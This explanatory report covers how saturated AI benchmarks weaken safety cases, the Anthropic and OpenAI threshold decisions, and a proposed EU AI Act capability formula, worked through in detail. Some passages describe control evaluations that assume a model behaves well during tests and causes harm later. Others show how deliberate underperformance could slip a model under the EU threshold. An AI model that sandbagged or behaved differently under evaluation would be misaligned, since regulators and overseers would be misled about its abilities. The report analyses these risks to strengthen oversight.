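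The number of tasks also limits what a low score can show. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time. At that rate, someone who tried ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

When a safety policy uses a benchmark to rule out a capability, the top of the plausible range matters more than the best estimate. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the upper end of its 95% range was 60 hours. A policy that required a horizon below 40 hours could not have relied on this result.

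### When a model passes the proxy test

Once a model passes an easy proxy test, its developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is incapable of causing serious harm, but the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. That skill would help someone make a weapon, but they would also need materials, equipment and practical experience. GPQA is an even looser proxy, since many of its questions are about subjects such as quantum states.

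The table uses invented figures to show how much a test result should change a regulator's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous. Before the test, the estimate is 10%.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test, good elicitation | 98% | 50% | 0.4% | 18% |
| Hard test, weak elicitation | 70% | 35% | 5% | 18% |
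| Easy test | 99% | 95% | 2% | 10% |

With good elicitation, a fail on the hard test cuts the estimated chance that a model is dangerous to less than a twentieth of its previous value. With weak elicitation, a fail only halves that chance, because many dangerous models fail too. A pass on the easy test barely changes the regulator's estimate, because nearly every model passes. A developer that reports a near-perfect score on such a test therefore gives the regulator no reason for alarm or reassurance.

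A harder proxy test would restore some of the evidence, but it would be expensive. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would mean paying for 3,200 hours of work.

### Anthropic's survey and OpenAI's precaution

One of the thresholds for Anthropic's ASL-4 safety level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Automated tests had helped to rule this out for earlier models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of these tests and that they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out that level.

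Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, none of whom concluded that the model met the threshold. They knew the job and could judge the model on real work, which is an advantage over a benchmark. But they worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they may have influenced one another. The sample was also so small that, even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had answered independently, up to 17% of Anthropic's researchers could have disagreed with them (at 95% confidence). The survey is reasonable evidence that the model could not yet replace a junior colleague, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

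OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. "High" covers models that could, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical" covers those that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but could not rule it out.

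OpenAI faced the same question at the next threshold six months later. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level. The precaution proved justified in this case, since waiting for firm evidence would have left the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

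If doubt about whether a model is dangerous is treated as a reason for safeguards, a developer can act without proof of danger. A saturated test can no longer rule out danger, so it becomes a reason not to release the model under normal conditions. As a result, some harmless models get expensive safeguards. The approach also leaves much to the developer's judgement, because no benchmark score determines how much doubt is enough.

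### The evidence that replaces saturated tests

Expert red teaming, in which specialists look for dangerous abilities, still gives information when a fixed test no longer does, because the specialists can follow up on answers and make the task harder until the model fails. Transformer notes that this is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. Uplift studies measure how much a model actually helps people by comparing those who attempt a task with AI to those who attempt it without. These studies can take months, and the developer may have released a stronger model by the time the results arrive.

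Outside auditors can check evidence that a developer would otherwise assess alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that readers of a public report can't tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that can rule out serious deception. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point and the next one for the leading companies in the near term. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible, so even a good audit still depends partly on the company's honesty.

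All these methods still test what a model can do. If a model can do something dangerous, the developer has to show that its safeguards prevent the harm. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted in the Transformer article that arguments that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm would fail within a year. His prediction was roughly right for OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions.

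Some safeguard tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Control evaluations, which Redwood Research is developing, instead assume that the model is actively trying to get around its safeguards. People devise strategies for an uncooperative model, such as behaving well during tests and causing harm later, and evaluators test whether the model can carry them out despite monitoring. If it can, the developer may have to strengthen the safeguards before release. In early 2025 Lawrence Chan of METR said that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests, which were still rudimentary and had no common standard.

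Under EU law, a developer can use proof of strong safeguards to meet its duty to reduce systemic risks, but not to take its model out of the systemic-risk tier. To leave that tier, it has to show that the model poses no such risks in the first place, usually by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models.

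## A proposed European capability threshold, worked through

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on models with high-impact capabilities, but it doesn't specify a test or score for identifying them. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest running a model on a small basket of benchmarks, combining the scores into one number and comparing it with a reference model's. Their report is one of six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025. The opinions in it are theirs, not the Commission's, and they leave open whether the method is suitable as a legal tool for deciding which models pose systemic risk. They publish a formula and the scores of 33 models, so anyone can check how the threshold would behave.

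### Choosing the tests

A benchmark has to meet five conditions to enter the basket. Researchers and developers should generally accept it, and more than 100 citations might be a sign that they do. It should measure general abilities or add a skill that the other tests miss, and it must not be saturated. Its questions must be public so that developers can assess their own models. Running it shouldn't cost more than about $1,000 or take one skilled person more than three days.

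| Proposed benchmark | What the model does | Authors' view of saturation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answers exam questions with ten options | Possibly close |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers hard science questions | Clearly not saturated |
| MATH level 5 | Solves the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | Apparently not saturated |
| HumanEval | Writes short programs | Plausibly saturated |
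| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Repairs software faults as an agent | Not discussed |
| MLE-bench, "lite" version | Does machine-learning engineering as an agent | Not discussed |

These conditions conflict because a test needs time to win acceptance, but many saturate within two years. HumanEval had 5,561 citations by July 2025, far more than GPQA's 823, but the authors already suspected that it no longer separated the best models. The cost limit causes a similar problem. ARC-AGI-3 still separates the leading models on its Standard harness, but GPT-6 Astra's best run there cost about $26,000.

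For expensive tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to prescribe a fixed subset, such as 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. This saves money but makes the score less precise. At a score of 70%, the standard error rises from 2 percentage points to 6.5. OpenAI has since found faults in at least 82 of the 500 tasks, so a representative 50 would contain about eight faulty ones.

### From four scores to one number

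The published example uses only the first four tests, so it leaves out agent tasks. It combines the scores by principal component analysis, a method for summarising related measurements in fewer numbers. With just two tests, each model could be plotted as a point on a chart, with its GPQA score along the bottom and its MATH score up the side. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the points would form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the line along the length of this cloud, and a model's position on the line replaces its two scores. The same method works in four dimensions, where it replaces four scores with one.

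The tests first need a common unit. For each one, the method takes a model's score x, subtracts the average score m of all the models and divides by the standard deviation s, a measure of how widely the scores spread. It then multiplies each result by a coefficient c, which sets the direction of the line, and adds them up:

S = c₁(x₁ − m₁)/s₁ + … + c₄(x₄ − m₄)/s₄

For GPQA Diamond, c is about 0.50 and s about 0.153, so each unit of score counts 0.50/0.153, or 3.27. With the averages gathered into one constant, the formula becomes

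S = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

where P, G, L and H are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval.

The scores in the report's first annex are fractions between 0 and 1, so 55% must be entered as 0.55. Entering 55 would put almost any model far above the threshold. A model with scores of 0.75, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90 gets 1.95 + 1.80 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25, or about 1.66.

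The example threshold is 0.99, the result for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows where it comes from, using averages calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Average of the 33 models | GPT-4o | Contribution to GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 57.4% | 73.5% | 0.42 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.3% | 43.9% | 0.15 |
| MATH level 5 | 44.5% | 47.6% | 0.07 |
| HumanEval | 72.5% | 90.2% | 0.35 |

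A model with average scores on all four tests gets about zero. The four coefficients are nearly equal. GPQA has the largest weight in the formula only because the models' scores on it are closest together, not because it reveals more about a model's ability.

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores, compared with about 25% if the four tests were unrelated. It is a reasonable summary, but it discards almost a third of the variation between models.

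The formula may also be more complicated than necessary. A plain average of the four scores gives GPT-4o 63.8% and the example model 70%, and it puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o as the formula does. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version with nearly equal weights and expect it to lose very little. Fixed equal weights would also suit a law better, because the weights from principal component analysis change when someone adds models to the table.

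### Where to put the threshold

The authors chose GPT-4o arbitrarily, as an illustration, and wrote that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's 0.99, but only two reach the 2.79 of o1-preview, an early version of o1. The authors leave the regulator to choose the model on legal, policy and risk grounds, so the formula doesn't determine how many developers the law would cover.

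GPT-4o's result is also an awkward place for a legal threshold, because other models are close to it. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have overtaken GPT-4o with four more right answers on GPQA's 198 questions. The gap is much wider higher up, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 1.34. If the threshold were halfway between them, at 1.56, either model would cross it only if its GPQA score changed by almost 7 points. A regulator could look for such gaps, although there may not be one where it wants the threshold.

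When the threshold needs updating, Hobbhahn and colleagues would set it between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest. This is circular, because the regulator must know which models are the most advanced before it can set the threshold that is supposed to identify them.

### An early exit from the assessment

To save weaker models the cost of the full basket, the proposal has three steps, with percentages that the authors call illustrative:

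1. The model takes MMLU-Pro. If it scores below 65%, the assessment ends and the model doesn't count as having high-impact capabilities.
2. It takes GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with limits of 40% and 45%. The wording doesn't make clear whether a model leaves if it misses one limit or only if it misses both.
3. It takes the remaining tests, and the formula gives the overall result.

In the published data, 19 of the 33 models would drop out after the first step, and none of those 19 has an overall result above 0.99. The steps therefore save a lot of testing without changing any model's classification, as long as the scores are sound.

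They also make it much easier for a developer to avoid the threshold by deliberately lowering its model's scores. If the example model's MMLU-Pro score falls from 75% to 64%, its overall result is still 1.37, well above 0.99, but the assessment ends before anyone calculates it. Without the early exit, the developer would have to lower the score to about 49%.

The difference is even greater for OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest model in the table. Its overall result would be 1.05 even if it got every MMLU-Pro question wrong, so it would still meet the threshold. With the early exit, a fall of 15 points is enough to keep it from meeting the threshold.

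Such a fall might not attract attention. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about as well as the example model on GPQA and MATH but only 68% on MMLU-Pro, so 64% would look like an ordinary weakness. The paper's answers to deliberate underperformance, such as damage to reputation and a ban on training models to score low, do little about a single modest shortfall.

A better rule would exempt a model from the full basket only if it scored below the limits on all three of these tests. On the published figures, 13 of the 33 models would still be exempt. The other 20 would have to be tested on the full basket, compared with 11 or 13 under the proposed steps. The three tests are cheap to run, and a developer trying to avoid the full basket would have to lower all three scores without creating a suspicious pattern.

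### Settings and broken runs

The GPQA score of gpt-oss varied by 6 points across different prompts and temperatures. A 6-point change moves the formula's result by 0.06 × 3.27, or about 0.20. Three of the other 32 models in the table are within 0.20 of GPT-4o, so a change of this size could determine whether the law covers them.

The fixed settings in the proposed protocol would remove much of this variation. But the protocol does not specify how much text a model may write, the setting behind the worst error in the published data. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, kept running out of tokens before answering. It scored −2.66 and came 31st of 33, while DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same developer, scored 1.83. R1 got 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so it would have left the assessment at the first step.

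The paper discloses this fault and says there may be others. There probably are, since it lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above o1-preview. It also fills in a few missing scores statistically. Both Llama 2 models are listed at 39.3% on GPQA, exactly the column average, so these scores were probably among those filled in.

Broken runs also affect the weights for every other model. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, which got 1.5% on GPQA, inflate the spread of GPQA scores. Without these two models, the standard deviation falls from 15.3 points to 12.8. If the coefficient stayed the same, GPQA's weight would rise from 3.27 to about 3.9.

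Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the ranking is under such disturbances. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points gave a tau of 0.91, meaning about 23 of the 528 pairs changed order. Removing any one benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing 30 randomly chosen models still gave 0.81 on average.

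The main text describes the method as robust enough for all practical purposes, while the annex describes the same analysis as preliminary and calls for a more rigorous one. The annex is more accurate, because tau measures the whole ranking and a legal threshold depends on one point in that ranking. If Mistral Large and GPT-4o changed places, tau would fall by only 0.004, but Mistral Large would cross the threshold. A more useful test would count how many models cross the threshold when their scores change by a realistic amount.

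The regulator could prevent many of these errors by supplying the complete test software, as the paper suggests, with a generous token limit. It should also reject and repeat any run with many missing answers before calculating a result.

### A scale that runs out

The maximum possible score is 4.90, which requires perfect scores on all four tests (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25). The best result in the table was o3-mini's 3.11. A model with 93% on GPQA Diamond, which Gemini 3 Pro reached in December 2025, and 95% on the other tests would get 4.33. That leaves 0.57 for all later progress on these tests, and a 6-point error on GPQA would change the score by a third of that amount.

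Models also bunch together near the top because the formula counts every percentage point on a test equally, even though a point near the ceiling takes a larger gain in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a logistic curve to account for this.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would instead replace saturated tests at each update, counting a test as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, a model within one point of 100% can miss only one question. HumanEval doesn't meet this definition in the published data, where the top three models score 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. Hobbhahn and colleagues still think it is plausibly saturated.

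Errors in the answer key could stop the rule from ever taking effect. If the key marks correct answers wrong on 3% of the questions, a perfect model would score about 97% and never come within a point of 100%. Under the proposal, the regulator could lower the ceiling to account for such errors, but it would first have to find them.

A better rule would also check whether the differences between the leading models are larger than chance alone would produce. This would catch a test with a faulty answer key even if nobody knew how many errors the key contained. But it would also flag a test on which all current models share a weakness, so someone would have to study the wrong answers before retiring the test.

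### Public, hidden and official tests

Public questions let a developer calculate its own score before release and repeat the regulator's calculation if it disagrees with the result. A small company can find out cheaply whether its model is near the threshold. But developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose. Accidental training would push some models over the threshold even though they aren't capable enough to belong there, and deliberate training for low scores would keep others below it.

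Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore allow for hidden test sets, which developers can't train on directly. Hidden sets may saturate as quickly as public ones, and they make a decision harder to contest. A developer whose model is just above the threshold may suspect that the answer key is wrong, but it can't show this without seeing the questions.

Using both public and hidden questions would avoid part of this conflict. Developers could assess themselves on the public questions, and the regulator could check some developers with hidden questions of equal difficulty. It could publish the hidden questions when it retired them so that outsiders could look for errors, though this might be too late for a developer that had already had to comply. Writing new questions for every update would cost money, and the regulator would have to show that they were as hard as the old ones.

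If the regulator ran all the tests itself, it could also prevent developers from choosing a weak set-up. At the proposed cost limit, running six tests on 40 models would cost $240,000, which the Commission can afford. Qualified staff may be harder to find. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

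Getting access to a model can also take months. According to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September 2026. It also got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 that month, five months after the company announced it. A five-month delay would take up almost the whole interval between the proposed updates.

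### What six-monthly updates would do to legal certainty

Under the proposal, the regulator would review the benchmarks, threshold, covered models and test instructions every six months. That is frequent for a law, but AI advances so quickly that a threshold fixed in early 2025 would soon have covered many models that were no longer among the most advanced.

If the reference changed from GPT-4o to o1-preview, the threshold would rise from 0.99 to 2.79. The example model, at 1.66, would lose its high-impact status without any change in what it can do. This reclassification fits the Act's comparative definition, but it doesn't make the model safer.

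A rising threshold alone is easy for developers to plan for because it can only remove duties, but new benchmarks are harder. Suppose a developer finds in January that its unfinished model is below the threshold, and the regulator replaces HumanEval with an agent test in July. If the model is unusually good at agent tasks, it may now be above the threshold. The developer couldn't have predicted this from its earlier results, because the new basket needs a new formula and its results are on a different scale.

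The legal procedure may also be too slow, because each update to a binding formula would probably need a new delegated act under Article 51(3). The Commission could avoid this by putting the basket in non-binding guidance, but developers would then be less certain of its legal effect.

The regulator could reduce the disruption by announcing each new basket one update in advance and applying to each model the version in force when its developer first notifies the regulator. Developers would then have a fixed target for about six months, but the basket would always be older, and more of its tests might be close to saturation.

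### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

A general capability score can miss a model that is mediocre overall but dangerous in one respect. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), therefore proposes a second trigger. The regulator would also test whether a model produces harmful output or behaves dangerously. In OpenAI's Make Me Pay test, for example, one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money.

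The tests would again come in stages to limit costs. Every general-purpose model would take the capability basket and some inexpensive tests of manipulation and loss of control. Models above a minimum capability, and those for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more demanding tests for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

This order leaves a gap in what the second trigger should cover. The first stage has no biological test, so a model with low general scores but detailed knowledge of pathogens might not reach the second stage unless someone classed its purpose as sensitive. A short biological and cybersecurity screen for every model would close much of this gap, at some extra cost.

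The available tests also vary in maturity. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing fairly mature, but testing for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. For loss of control, he cites METR's time horizon, but that is another capability measure and can't show whether a model would try to escape control. Many widely used safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so the second trigger might often identify the same models as the first.

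GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. A regulator would need a common protocol before it could apply one limit to the results, as it does for the capability basket.

Developers could influence this trigger differently, by training a model to refuse the harmful requests in a test. If the model also refuses them in ordinary use, it is safer, which is what the regulator wants. But a model that refuses only requests resembling the test would pass without being safer. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, mixes public and private prompts to make this harder. According to Vanschoren, many models still fail on more than 10% of its prompts.

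A refusal is also weak evidence of what a model could do without its safeguards. This matters most for models whose weights are public, because users can retrain them. The second trigger is therefore useful for adding models that the capability test misses, but passing it should not exempt a model that the capability test has identified.

### Official steps in 2026

The Commission did not make its criteria for systemic risk a priority for 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. There is no public sign that it has adopted the formula or the second trigger.

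However, it has begun to build some of what either would need. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has met for the first time and that the Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Hobbhahn and colleagues want a group of experts to oversee the choice of benchmarks, which the panel might be able to do. The whistleblower channel could help expose developers that train models to score low.

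The AI Office has also chosen a consortium to develop cybersecurity evaluations and carry out technical assessments on demand. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the consortium consists of the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory. This work could support a second trigger covering cyberattacks, but it doesn't measure the general abilities in the capability basket.

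The Joint Research Centre is comparing the capabilities, performance, limitations and risks of leading American, European and Chinese models. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that the Centre runs the Chinese models, whose weights are public, on its own secure computers and needed no special access from their developers. The proposed threshold needs scores from many models tested in the same way, and this project could supply them, though the Commission's spokesman described it only as a comparative scientific analysis.
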